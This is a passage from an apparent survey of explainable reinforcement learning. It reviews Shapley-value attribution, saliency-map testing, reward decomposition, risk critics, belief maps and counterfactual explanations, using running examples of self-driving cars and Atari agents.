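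For an agent, v could stand for several things. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, argue that earlier work had not thought through what the choice means. Their framework, SVERL, now covers three quantities:

- **Behaviour** is the probability that the agent takes the action.
- **Performance** is the return the agent can expect if it has to choose in this state without the hidden features and acts normally everywhere else.
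- **The value estimate** is the return that someone would predict from the known features, while the agent itself still observes everything.

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, compare these in an example where a car follows road signs with two features, an arrow and a distance. The first sign points right and shows 10 miles, and the second points left and shows 2. Each action gives a reward of −1 and arriving adds 10, so the expected return is 8 at the first junction and 9 at the second. Turning left at the first junction would lead to an equally short route. Turning right at the second would take the car off the map, for a return of −1.

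At the first junction, someone who knows neither feature gives turning right a probability of 0.5, because the car turns right at one of its two junctions. Either the arrow or the distance is enough to identify the junction and raise the probability to 1. Revealing the arrow therefore adds 0.5 if it is revealed before the distance and 0 if it is revealed after, an average of 0.25. The distance also gets 0.25, for the same reason.

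The contributions are different when we explain the car's performance. The car can expect a return of 8 whichever way it turns, so each feature contributes 0. They are different again when we explain the value estimate. If neither feature is known, the best estimate is 8.5, the average over the two junctions. Knowing either feature or both lowers it to 8, so each feature contributes half of the 0.5 drop, or −0.25.

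| Quantity explained | First junction: arrow, distance | Second junction: arrow, distance |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour (the turn taken) | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Performance | 0, 0 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| Value estimate | −0.25, −0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |

At the second junction, a car that guessed would have an expected return of only 4, so the features share a gain of 5. The sign determines the car's turn at both junctions, but the turn matters only at the second.

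Researchers who explain an action by attributing the value estimate can therefore reach badly wrong conclusions. In a game of noughts and crosses described in both papers, the agent has to block its opponent or lose. The opponent's two marks contribute most to performance, as expected. But all nine squares contribute exactly 0 to the value estimate, because the agent always blocks and every game ends in a draw. Similarly, if a car always avoided pedestrians without lowering its return, a pedestrian would contribute nothing to its value estimate.

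Shapley values also depend on how the calculation fills in hidden features. SVERL averages over states that the agent visits and that match the known features. Suppose the car that responds to stripes brakes in 1% of all steps, and pedestrians and stripes always appear together. Knowing that either is present then raises the probability of braking from 0.01 to 1, so each gets a contribution of 0.495. The pedestrian gets half the credit for braking, although the network ignores pedestrians.

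The alternative is to fill in each hidden feature independently of the known ones. This gives the stripes 0.99 and the pedestrian 0, which accurately reflects how the network decides. Beechey and colleagues mostly avoid this approach because it tests the policy on combinations of features that may never occur, where they consider its response hard to interpret. But a safety engineer needs to test the car on one such combination, a pedestrian without stripes.

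### Testing claims based on saliency maps

All attribution methods produce numbers that people must interpret to explain an agent's behaviour. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) checked how well researchers had supported such explanations. From a set of 90 papers, they collected 46 claims, in 11 papers, that were based on saliency maps. All 46 treated the marked areas as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 went on to explain its behaviour. Only 3 had further experimental support, which in one case was just more saliency maps from other runs of the game.

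One of the untested claims, about safety, was that an agent in a road-crossing game "correctly ignores" distant cars and focuses on "much more dangerous" ones nearby. Another was that an agent had mistaken a diver for an enemy. Atrey and colleagues doubt that any experiment could disprove the second claim.

They propose that researchers specify which objects the map marks, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and how it behaves as a result. Researchers can then change the game state and check whether the map changes as it should if the claim is true.

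Changing the game's state tests more than changing pixels does. A blurry spot alters the image but nothing in the game, and the game would never produce such a frame, so the network's response may have little to do with how it plays. What the blur removed is also unclear, because a spot over a gap in a wall hides both the gap and whatever else the network associates with that part of the screen. If researchers move the gap within the game and let the game redraw the screen, the network gets a normal frame in which only the gap's position has changed. Atrey and colleagues did this with ToyBox, which recreates several Atari games and lets researchers edit their state, and repeated each test with gradient, blur and object-masking maps.

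In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Good agents often open a tunnel through the wall, which lets the ball bounce around above it and hit many bricks. Saliency maps highlight the area around the tunnel, but this is poor evidence that the agent can aim at tunnels wherever they appear. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel's saliency fell if it moved left and rose if it moved right. Mirroring the ball and paddle along with the bricks did not restore the original pattern either. The saliency therefore depended on the tunnel's position, not just its presence. They measured saliency rather than where the ball went, so the agent may still be able to aim at tunnels in other positions.

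In Amidar, the player travels along a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The on-screen score was often as salient as the player's figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues reset the displayed score at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. The agent's rewards differed between these conditions, mainly because it died early in some of them, but the saliency of the score stayed much the same.

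For the object-masking maps, the correlation between changes in saliency and changes in reward ranged from 0.041 to 0.274. Even the highest correlation accounts for less than 8% of the variation. The paper's text describes all but one of these correlations as insignificant, but its appendix lists three of the four as statistically significant. All four are weak, so someone monitoring the maps would have had little warning that the agent had started to play badly.

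Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies in Amidar to test whether an agent had learned to watch for nearby threats, as its saliency maps seemed to suggest. An enemy's distance from the player was unrelated to its saliency for four of the five enemies and only very weakly related for the other. Before the enemies were moved, the object-masking maps had shown no consistent pattern across the five enemies over 1,000 frames, but the blur maps had shown slightly higher saliency for nearer enemies (correlations of −0.19 to −0.32 between distance and saliency). Something else that tends to happen when enemies are close may have produced that pattern.

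Atrey and colleagues trained one kind of agent on two games, so their experiments show that these inferences can fail but not how often.

### Maps as a source of hypotheses

Atrey and colleagues still consider saliency maps useful as an exploratory tool for forming hypotheses that other experiments can test. In their Amidar experiment, for example, the maps highlighted the score display, which few people would otherwise have thought to tamper with. Tampering with it revealed that the agent's play did depend on it.

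The best example of the maps' usefulness is an agent that Greydanus and colleagues trained to play Ms. Pac-Man, where the player has to avoid ghosts. The agent played poorly, and its maps marked the corridors but not the ghosts. This led the researchers to examine the reward function, and they found that being caught by a ghost earned a reward of zero, so the agent received no direct penalty for the main danger in the game. The maps alone could not have established this, but they helped the researchers find it.

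Shapley values can be used in the same way. Beechey and colleagues studied an agent playing Minesweeper, a puzzle in which the player must avoid hidden mines. They noticed that some unopened squares with mines under them contributed negatively to the agent's performance, and suspected that seeing these squares made the agent more likely to open them. They then calculated how much each square contributed to the probability that the agent would open it, and the results supported their suspicion.

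### Attribution research in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has greatly reduced the computation needed to estimate Shapley values. An exact calculation for n features has to consider 2ⁿ sets of features, or about 69 billion when n is 36. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train one neural network to estimate v(C) and another to output the Shapley values directly. In a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with 8 features, the estimates were close to the exact values. Training took about as many updates in versions with 24 to 36 features, but no exact values exist for comparison, so the accuracy of those estimates is unknown. Beechey and Şimşek say that user studies are still needed.

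*ReShap* (2026) applies Shapley values to agents that see images. It first condenses each image into a few features, then attributes the policy's output to those features and trains a readable surrogate. An engineer still has to work out what each feature stands for.

*XAI-Guided Fourier Domain Generalisation for Pure-Simulation Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses attributions during training, to prepare a policy for the real world. An attribution map from an earlier policy marks the regions that matter for control, and the method varies the appearance of the other regions more. If the earlier policy relied on white stripes, the method would tend to preserve them, and the new policy could learn the same fault.

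*A Differentiable Atari VCS* explains that nobody can confirm that an attribution map reflects a deep network's true reason for a decision, because that reason is unknown. The paper offers a simulated Atari console whose workings are fully known, so that researchers can compare attributions with a correct answer. This tests the attribution method, but an explanation of a particular agent's decision still needs its own test.

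Researchers still make the kind of inference that Atrey and colleagues criticised. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) studies an agent that guides an aircraft around a no-fly zone to a target. The paper interprets an increase in the target's salience as a sign of the agent's "dual focus on maintaining safety while advancing toward its goal". The saliency map shows only that the coordinates of the zone and the target affect the agent's output. An agent rewarded for flying as close to the zone as possible would also be sensitive to those coordinates.

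### Sensitivity to a hazard

The same gap between sensitivity and safety exists at the crossing. The blur method squares every change, so its maps don't show whether blurring an object raised or lowered an action's score. The pedestrian scored 6.5 because blurring it lowered the score for braking by 3 and raised the score for keeping speed by 2. It would also have scored 6.5 if blurring it had raised the score for braking by 3 and lowered the score for keeping speed by 2, even though its presence would then have made the car less likely to brake.

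Shapley values for behaviour have a sign, so they would distinguish these two cars. But a robot taxi that is rewarded for picking up passengers, and not penalised for collisions, might brake for pedestrians because they could want a ride. If a pedestrian raised its probability of braking by the same amount as for a car that has learned to avoid collisions, every attribution of the action would look the same for both. They would behave differently only once the taxi was full and could no longer earn a reward by stopping.

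A dark area on a map also doesn't prove that the agent ignored what was there. Greydanus and colleagues trained an agent that won over 95% of its games of Pong, but just before some of its best shots, the map highlighted little besides the agent's own paddle and left the ball dark. They attribute this to the game's predictability. Their agents also have a memory, and the method blurs only the current frame, so what an agent saw a moment earlier can still affect its action. Similarly, a pedestrian who barely shows up on a self-driving car's map may have influenced the car through earlier frames.

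An engineer could tell the taxi from the careful car by filling the vehicle's seats in a simulator and seeing whether it still brakes, or by checking whether its expected reward for driving on includes a penalty for hitting someone.

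## Explaining an action by its expected consequences

A car that avoids collisions and a robot taxi that stops for possible customers can brake for a pedestrian in the same way and have identical attributions, even though they expect different rewards from braking. Reward decomposition keeps a separate action value for each part of the reward function, so people can see which kinds of reward favoured an action and which counted against it.

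### A value for each part of the reward

Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, start from a reward function that is a sum of meaningful components. For every action, the agent learns one value per component, and these add up to the ordinary action value:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₙ(s, a)

The agent takes the action with the highest total. To explain why it preferred action a₁ to action a₂, we subtract their values component by component:

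Δᵢ = Qᵢ(s, a₁) − Qᵢ(s, a₂)

The list of these differences is the reward difference explanation. At the crossing, it looks like this:

| Component | Brake | Keep speed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 3 | 8 | −5 |
| Collision | −1 | −12 | +11 |
| Comfort | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Total | 1 | −4 | +5 |

The taxi's list would show an advantage for fares and nothing for collisions.

Three components are easy to read, but some agents have many more. The reward function of an agent for the video game Dota 2, for example, had over ten. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation, which contains the fewest advantages that justify the choice and the fewest disadvantages that show why all those advantages were needed. For braking, the calculation goes as follows:

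1. Add up the disadvantages. Braking loses 5 on progress and 1 on comfort, which makes 6.
2. Take the advantages from the largest down until their sum exceeds this total. The collision difference of 11 is enough by itself.
3. Leave out the smallest advantage selected and add up the rest. Only one was selected, so the sum is 0.
4. Find the fewest disadvantages that add up to more than this sum, preferring larger ones. Here that is progress.

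The explanation is that the car braked because the lower collision penalty outweighed the lost progress. Comfort drops out.

The explanation depends on how the designers divided the reward. Suppose they had split the collision penalty into injury and damage, with a difference of 5.5 each. Neither alone would outweigh the 6 points lost, so the explanation would need both. Step 3 would then give 5.5, which progress alone doesn't exceed, so the explanation would also have to include comfort. The total values and the car's decision would be the same, but the explanation would have four components instead of two.

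Some reward functions return only one number. *TalkToAgent* (2025) has a language model rewrite the function's code so that it returns each component separately. This requires access to the code, and the rewritten function will still lack any component that the designers left out.

### Values that match the agent's later behaviour

Each component's value includes future rewards, so it depends on what the agent does next. An earlier training method, the Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA), learns each component as if the agent will later choose whatever is best for that component. Suppose the car keeps its speed now and can either brake or drive on at the next step. Braking would be worth 1 for progress and −1 for collisions, and driving on would be worth 6 and −10. The totals are 0 and −4, so the car should brake. But HRA combines the progress from driving on with the collision penalty from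 braking, for a total of 5 that neither action can achieve. A passenger shown these values would wrongly conclude that keeping speed now offers a lot of progress at little risk, and the car might keep its speed because of the same error.

Juozapaitis and colleagues correct this with decomposed reward Q-learning. It first finds the next action a⁺ with the highest total value, then uses that action to update every component:

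Qᵢ(s, a) ← Qᵢ(s, a) + α[rᵢ + γQᵢ(s′, a⁺) − Qᵢ(s, a)]

In the example, the components are now 1 and −1, which is what the car will get if it brakes at the next step. Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that every component converges to its correct value when the agent stores its values in a table. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, so they tested networks in Cliffworld, a grid with cliffs, monsters, gold and treasure. The grid is small enough that they could calculate the correct values exactly. The new method's errors fell to nearly zero, while HRA's stayed large. In a cell directly below the treasure, the HRA agent kept moving into a wall until the episode ended. Its values for moving into the wall included gold that it could collect only by going elsewhere.

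They also examined agents for Lunar Lander, in which a rocket has to land gently. Its reward function includes shaping rewards, which designers add to guide learning, such as a reward for getting closer to the landing pad. The agent trained with the new method consistently landed safely. But close to the pad, where avoiding a crash should matter most, its preferences came almost entirely from the shaping rewards for speed and distance, and the crash penalty hardly mattered. Watching the landings could not have revealed this. An engineer who later removed the shaping rewards might also remove most of what makes the agent land gently.

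An HRA agent in the same game preferred doing nothing to firing its engine, even though doing nothing led to a crash. The decomposition showed that doing nothing avoided penalties for fuel, speed and instability. Some components also had large positive values even though they could only produce penalties, an error that a single total would probably have hidden. The researchers traced the error to the optimisation algorithm, which sometimes produced small positive values early in training that later updates amplified.

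### Reward bars and policy summaries

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining reinforcement learning to mere mortals*, studied how bar charts of these values affect non-experts' understanding of an agent. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues then combined the bars with still images of states chosen by HIGHLIGHTS. They ran one study with 127 participants, using a simulated highway, and another with 159, using Pac-Man. Each participant saw either states that HIGHLIGHTS selected as important or a random sample of states, with or without reward bars. The groups with bars saw still images, and the others saw videos.

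For every pair of reward components, participants had to work out which one the agent prioritised or whether it was indifferent between them. One highway agent, for example, earned 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for driving in the right-hand lane.

Reward bars significantly improved the answers in both studies. HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Pac-Man, and adding it to the bars did not significantly improve answers overall, though it may help when priorities are close. For the highway agent just described, 55% of answers were correct with bars and HIGHLIGHTS together, 44% with bars and random states, 26% with HIGHLIGHTS alone and 18% with neither. The confidence intervals for the first two figures overlap considerably. Participants gave better answers with the bars than with the HIGHLIGHTS videos, but they were no more confident or satisfied.

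Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task suited the bars unusually well, because the bars show almost exactly what participants had to identify. The highway study also provides little evidence about safety. Every agent lost 3 points if it crashed, and the episode ended, but the bars covered only speeding up, changing lanes and the right-hand lane, so participants could not tell from them to what extent an agent chose an action to avoid a crash.

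The agents in both studies used HRA. Septon and colleagues write that an agent's decomposed values "reflect its true decision-making policy", which is correct in the sense that an HRA agent picks the action with the highest sum of these values. But the values shown in the bars can be badly wrong as predictions of what will happen next, because HRA assumes a different future for each component.

### Estimating risk after training

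Many agents choose actions without decomposed values, and retraining them may be impractical. Shefin, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *xSRL*, leave the agent's policy as it is and train two separate networks, called critics, to predict its future. One estimates the task reward and the other the cost of breaking safety constraints:

Q_risk(s, a) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …]

Here c is the cost at each step if the agent takes action a now and then follows its policy. In their tasks, violating a constraint ends the episode, so if a violation costs 1 and there is no discounting, Q_risk is the probability that the agent will eventually violate a constraint.

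xSRL adds these estimates to a policy graph made with CAPS. Each node shows the average task value and risk for its group of states, and averages can hide rare dangers. Suppose the node "pedestrian closer than 9 m" contains 980 visits to marked crossings with a risk of 2% and 20 visits to unmarked streets with a risk of 60%. The node would show a risk of about 3%.

The main experiments used a navigation task in which an agent must reach a goal without hitting obstacles. Shefin and colleagues used the graph to find high-risk states, then forced the agent to take harmful actions there. When they did this in half of those states, the agent's safety score fell by about 72%. They also tried three ways to protect the agent. AdvExRL and RRL-MF add a separate safety policy, while SQRL trains for the task and for safety together.

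To test fidelity, they compared the graphs with about 2,000 steps of each agent's behaviour:

| Agent | Actions predicted correctly | Error in risk | Error in task value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 63.4% | 44.5% | 30.4% |
| Unprotected, under attack | 42.8% | 43.1% | 39.2% |
| AdvExRL | 34.25% | 33.2% | 32.6% |
| RRL-MF | 31.7% | 48.4% | 27.4% |
| SQRL | 32.4% | 62.8% | 25.6% |

The paper reports a risk error below 33.5% even under attack, but only AdvExRL achieves this. For all three protected agents, the graph predicted only about a third of the actions, so an operator could not rely on it to anticipate the agent's next action.

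Shefin and colleagues also recruited 270 people. A third saw only the critics' estimates for individual states, a third saw the CAPS graph, and a third saw the full xSRL graph. All watched videos of the agent and answered questions about what it would probably do in a high-risk state, why it had chosen an action, and whether it would reach the goal safely.

| Explanation | Correct answers, unprotected agents | Correct answers, protected agents |
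|---|---|---|
| Critics' estimates only | 48.1% | 68.9% |
| CAPS graph | 60.4% | 73.7% |
| xSRL graph | 60.4% | 77.4% |

The graph seems to have helped much more than the risk estimates. Adding the estimates to the graph made no difference for unprotected agents and raised accuracy for protected agents by 3.7 percentage points, or ten answers out of 270, which could easily be chance. Shefin and colleagues nevertheless treat their results as confirming their hypothesis that the combination works best.

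Participants also judged which of two agents was safer. Averaged over the three kinds of protection, 84% chose correctly with CAPS, 81% with xSRL and 70% with the estimates alone. Shefin and colleagues suggest that the graphs helped because they showed whether the agent reached its goal. People can use this to pick the safer agent without understanding why it acted that way.

### The agent's expectation or an observer's forecast

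xSRL's critics forecast what will happen when a policy acts, and such a forecast can be accurate even if the policy never represented the risk. Take the car that responds to white stripes, on an unmarked street with a pedestrian 6 m ahead. A critic trained on recordings that include such streets would assign a high risk to keeping speed. Engineers would want to know this, but it doesn't explain why the car drives on.

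If the car chose by decomposed values, its own collision penalty for keeping speed would be close to zero. This would explain the decision by showing that the car's values do not reflect the danger. Engineers would learn most from comparing this penalty with the one from the other method, since a large gap reveals a danger that the car's values leave out. At a marked crossing, both methods would show a high collision penalty for keeping speed, but neither would show that the car is responding to the stripes.

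A critic can also help determine the agent's action. Shefin and colleagues use their critic in a shield, which replaces the agent's action with one from a safety policy whenever the estimated risk exceeds a threshold. "The estimated risk was too high" faithfully explains why the shield intervened, but not why the original policy proposed the dangerous action. The xSRL graph labels each action as a task decision or a safety decision, depending on which policy made most of the choices in that group of states. An action labelled as a task decision may therefore include some interventions by the shield.

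Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) proved in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* that, in general, an agent's expectations cannot be recovered from its action values after training. Suppose a delivery robot can take a route past a school or one through a car park, and both are worth 2 points. The value is 2 whichever route the robot's training led it to expect, so the route can't be worked out from the value. Running the robot in a simulator would show what it does now, which may differ from the experience that produced its values.

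Their solution is to record expected future states during training. Alongside each action value, the agent keeps a belief map H(s, a), which counts how often it expects to visit every later combination of state and action, discounted by how far off the visit lies. Whenever training updates the action value, it updates the map in the same way:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α[1(s, a) + γH(s′, a⁺) − H(s, a)]

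Here 1(s, a) adds one visit to the current combination, and a⁺ is the best next action. If we multiply each expected visit by its reward and add the results, we get exactly Q(s, a). The map therefore accounts for the whole value the agent acts on, although the agent doesn't consult the map.

Yau and colleagues compared belief maps with simulations in blackjack. One agent, trained on a small, fixed set of past games, learned to stop drawing cards too early. Its belief map showed that it did so because it overestimated how often drawing a card would take it over 21. An accurate forecast of the game would not have revealed this mistake, because it was in the agent's values.

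The exact match holds only for agents that store their values in a table and start with every entry at zero. For neural networks, the map is an approximation, and Yau and colleagues warn that it could lead people to attribute the wrong intention to an agent. After an accident, this could lead to misplaced blame.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes a test of intention based on behaviour instead of stored values. If an agent adapts its behaviour when an outcome is fixed in advance, it intended that outcome. Engineers could test the car and the taxi by continuing their training in a simulator where pedestrians always get out of the way in time. A car that had braked to avoid collisions would learn to drive on, while the taxi would keep braking because it could still earn a fare. The test needs an agent that can adapt, so engineers can't apply it to a single recorded decision.

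### When the reward will arrive

An action value also hides when rewards and penalties are due. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, replace it with a list of expected rewards for each of the next N steps, plus one entry for everything later. With N = 3, the list is

[E(r₀), γE(r₁), γ²E(r₂), all later rewards]

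and its entries add up to Q(s, a).

In their example, a drone with a discount factor of 0.95 can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. Flying up is worth 3.26, which is [0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26] when listed by time step, and flying down is worth 3.52, or [0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81]. Both routes earn 4 points before discounting, so the drone flies down only because the coins come sooner. Similarly, if a car ignored a distant hazard because of a low discount factor, the list would show a penalty that is smaller the further away the hazard is.

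The lists can also show whether a choice has lasting effects. In the submarine game Seaquest, Towers and colleagues compared firing now with doing nothing. Firing brought a similar reward slightly sooner, and after that the expected rewards were the same. The agent would probably fire soon either way. If a comparison between braking and keeping speed looked like this, the car would only be deciding when to brake.

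Each entry is an average, so a guaranteed penalty of 1 and a 1% chance of a penalty of 100 both appear as −1. Towers and colleagues can read their entries as probabilities because the rewards in their Atari examples are either 0 or 1. The list also doesn't show what a reward is for. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) therefore splits expected rewards by time and component. For the crossing, it could show how much of the collision penalty of 12 is expected at each of the next few steps.

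Towers and colleagues train a new network, the student, to imitate the original agent and predict the lists, and they explain the student rather than the original. The student chooses actions by adding up its predictions, so the lists are part of how it decides. With N = 25, students scored slightly higher than the originals in all three games tested, for example 399 against 387 in Breakout. Similar scores do not guarantee that the original agent would make the same choice for the same reason in a particular dangerous situation. An engineer could avoid this problem by deploying the student, but an accident investigator has to explain the agent that was driving.

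### Chains of cause and effect

People often want to hear what will happen rather than how many points it is worth. Of the works on expected outcomes that Saulières reviews, 16 describe future states and 10 describe future rewards. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) connects states to rewards with an action influence model, a graph whose arrows show how each action affects one variable, how that variable affects others, and how the chain ends in a reward. For the car, braking would lower its speed, which would shorten its stopping distance and so prevent a collision.

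The main example is an agent that plays a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. People draw the arrows from causes to effects by hand. During training, a regression model estimates the strength of each effect from recorded steps of play. To explain why the agent took an action, the method follows the arrows to the reward and reports the beginning and end of the chain, leaving out most of the middle.

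The method explains why the agent didn't take a different action by comparing the two actions' chains of expected consequences. For example, a user might ask why the agent built a supply depot instead of barracks. The agent has one depot, and the model estimates that it would need three before barracks became the better choice. The explanation is that the agent built the depot because having more depots helps it reach its goal of destroying more enemy units and buildings.

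Madumal and colleagues tested how well the models predicted agents' actions in six environments. Accuracy was 91% to 95% in StarCraft II but only about 57% for a two-legged walking robot, whose continuous actions the method could not handle well. They then showed StarCraft II clips to 120 people, who asked questions about the agent and predicted its next action in eight new clips. A correct prediction earned 2 points and "I don't know" earned 1, so someone who always answered "I don't know" would score 8 out of 16.

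| Explanation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Causal chains | 10.90 |
| Causal chains with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| Variables that the action is likely to increase | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

Participants who saw the simpler causal chains did significantly better than those who saw no explanation or the list of variables. Participants who saw the more detailed chains did not do significantly better than either of those groups. Those who saw causal chains did not trust the agent significantly more than the others did.

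The study shows that causal chains help people predict this agent, but not that the agent reasons with them. Madumal and colleagues describe their model as an approximation of the environment's causal structure, but a later paper on the same approach, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), says the model captures relationships in the "agent's knowledge about the world". Yet people supply the arrows, and the regression measures how actions change the game, so nothing in the model comes from inside the agent's network. If engineers built such a model for the car that responds to stripes, it would produce the correct explanation that braking prevents collisions with pedestrians, but it would produce the same explanation for a car that had learned to recognise people.

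## Contrastive and counterfactual explanations: changing the action, the situation or the training

Contrastive and counterfactual explanations rely on changing an agent's action, situation or training. To explain why an agent took one action rather than another, researchers can force the other action, called the foil, and compare what follows. To explain what would have had to be different for the agent to act differently, they can change the situation it faced or the experience it learned from. For example, a hand-drawn causal model can give the same explanation for a car that brakes when it recognises people and a car that brakes in response to white stripes. Removing the stripes distinguishes them, because only the first car still brakes. Saulières notes that methods that look for a changed situation are under-represented in the field.

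### Playing out the alternative action

With reward decomposition, a passenger can see how many points the agent would have lost by choosing the foil. A rollout, a simulated run of the agent from a given state, shows what would have happened if it had.

Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, start from a question about a whole course of action. Their example agent crosses a grid with traps, a forest and a monster, and the user wants to know why it moves up and then right instead of going right until it hits a wall and then up. They turn this foil into a policy by adding two sets of action values:

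Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a)

Q_t holds the agent's own values, and Q_I gives the actions in the user's question a bonus large enough to overturn the agent's preference. The bonus is weighted by exp(−(d/σ)²), so it shrinks with the distance d from the state where the question arose. If σ is 2, the weight is 0.78 at a distance of 1, 0.37 at a distance of 2 and practically zero at 6. The foil policy therefore follows the user's suggestion at first and then returns to what the agent learned.

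The method simulates both policies and translates the states they pass through into concepts that people understand, such as being next to the monster. It then reports the consequences that occur under the agent's policy but not under the foil. When outcomes are random, the method can produce a single sequence of events by picking the most probable next state at every step. This is dangerous in safety-relevant situations. If keeping speed hits the pedestrian in 30% of runs, the reported sequence may be one in which nobody gets hurt. Van der Waa and colleagues mention an alternative that keeps all the probabilities but makes the explanation more complicated.

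In a survey of 82 people, participants preferred example explanations that covered the agent's strategy and gave plenty of information. The survey did not test how well they understood the explanations.

Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, show the outcomes of the agent's chosen action and an alternative side by side. To simulate the alternative, their method, COViz, makes the agent take its second-best action once and then follow its own policy for k more steps (seven in their highway simulation). A video shows the real car and a red rectangle that follows the alternative path. At the crossing, the second-best action is swerving, so a passenger who wonders why the car didn't simply drive on would see the wrong comparison. The algorithm could use an alternative that the user picks, but Amitai and colleagues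 leave this for future work.

Two studies tested COViz with the reward bars described earlier, asking participants which of two kinds of reward an agent gave more weight to. In the first study, each of the 115 participants saw one of three types of explanation. In the second, all 49 participants saw all three.

| Explanation | Correct answers, first study | Correct answers, second study |
|---|---|---|
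| Clips of the agent only | 31% | not tested |
| COViz | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| COViz and reward bars | 64% | 63% |

The combination did significantly better than either method alone, perhaps because the bars show what the agent expects and the videos show what those expectations look like on the road. Yet 53% of participants in the second study ranked it last, and 57% ranked COViz first. All the agents had the same collision penalty and no question was about it, so the results don't show whether people can use COViz to judge how an agent treats danger.

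### What happens after the foil

Amitai and colleagues first tried to select clips the way HIGHLIGHTS does, by the gap between action values. This failed because in those states the agent had a strong incentive to steer straight back, so the two paths looked almost identical. They instead chose states where the two paths ended in situations with very different values.

Besides the choice of clips, the duration of the foil, or alternative action, can change what a viewer concludes. Suppose a car covers 2 m per step and needs 5 m to stop, and it brakes for a pedestrian 8 m ahead. If it had kept its speed for one step and then returned to its policy, it would have started braking at 6 m and stopped 1 m short. A passenger who watched this rollout would conclude that the car had braked too early. If it had kept its speed for two steps, it would have started braking at 4 m and hit the pedestrian.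 Both rollouts are correct answers to "Why did the car brake rather than keep its speed?", because the question doesn't specify for how long. Readers of such an explanation need to know which policy took over after the foil, and when.

Amitai and colleagues suggest forcing the agent to take a sequence of actions instead of a single one. *ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) searches for action sequences that would have prevented a failure, because an explanation that mentions only features of the current state doesn't show how to avoid the failure.

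Every rollout also depends on the simulator. Van der Waa and colleagues allow the simulator to be a model learned from data, but a foil leads to states that a good agent avoids. If the car has nearly always braked for pedestrians, its data contain few examples of what happens when it doesn't, so the model's predictions of those outcomes are largely guesswork.

*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) points out that even when a simulator's probabilities are exactly right, they may not determine what another action would have done in a particular case. For example, suppose a car braked and still hit a pedestrian. In the simulator, braking in that state leads to a collision in 10% of runs and swerving in 30%, so swerving is the worse choice in general. An accident investigator wants to know whether swerving would have prevented this particular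 collision. The percentages fit a world in which braking fails only on slippery patches, where swerving fails too, so the car would still have hit the pedestrian. They also fit a world in which braking fails only when the pedestrian freezes and swerving fails only when the pedestrian jumps aside, so swerving would have prevented the collision.

Earlier methods usually assume one causal model and report its answer. Lally and colleagues instead calculate the lowest and highest probability across all causal models that fit the data. In the investigator's case, the probability of a collision after swerving could be anywhere from 0 to 1. The researchers narrow such ranges with two assumptions, which an expert can drop if they don't suit the environment. One of them, counterfactual stability, narrows the investigator's range to exactly 1. Swerving makes a collision more likely and a safe outcome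 less likely, so under this assumption swerving would also have led to a collision on any occasion when braking did. That certainty depends on the assumption, since the simulator supplies only the two percentages.

Even with both assumptions, the ranges can stay wide. Their average width was 0.08 in a fairly predictable gridworld but 0.55 in a less predictable version.

### The nearest situation with a different action

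Other methods leave the action alone and search for a different situation s′ in which the agent would take the desired action a′:

minimise d(s, s′), subject to π(s′) = a′

Here d measures how much the situation has changed. At the crossing, where the pedestrian is 6 m ahead, the answer is "had the pedestrian been beyond 9 m", a change of 3 m. Unlike a saliency score, this answer shows the passenger what has to change and by how much.

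For an agent that sees images, the search for a counterfactual has to produce an image. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from Pac-Man in which the agent doesn't take the shortest route to a pill, and a viewer can't tell whether it is avoiding a ghost or has missed the route. In the counterfactual image, the ghost is gone and the agent takes the shortest route, which suggests that it was avoiding the ghost.

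Huber and colleagues describe an earlier method by Olson and colleagues (2021), which trains one network to remove whatever reveals the agent's action from its internal representation. A second network redraws the frame from what is left plus a different action. People who saw these images could identify a Space Invaders agent that could not see its own laser cannon, because the images changed other objects but left the cannon unchanged. However, the training does not directly test whether the agent would take the new action in the redrawn frame.

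GANterfactual-RL generates counterfactual frames by image translation, as in turning photographs of horses into photographs of zebras. It sorts recorded frames by the action the agent took in them, then trains a network to turn a frame from one group into a frame from another. The network is trained to produce frames that look real and that a second network, trained to predict the agent's actions, assigns to the intended group. Training also penalises changes that the network cannot undo when it translates the frame back, to keep the rest of the picture the same.

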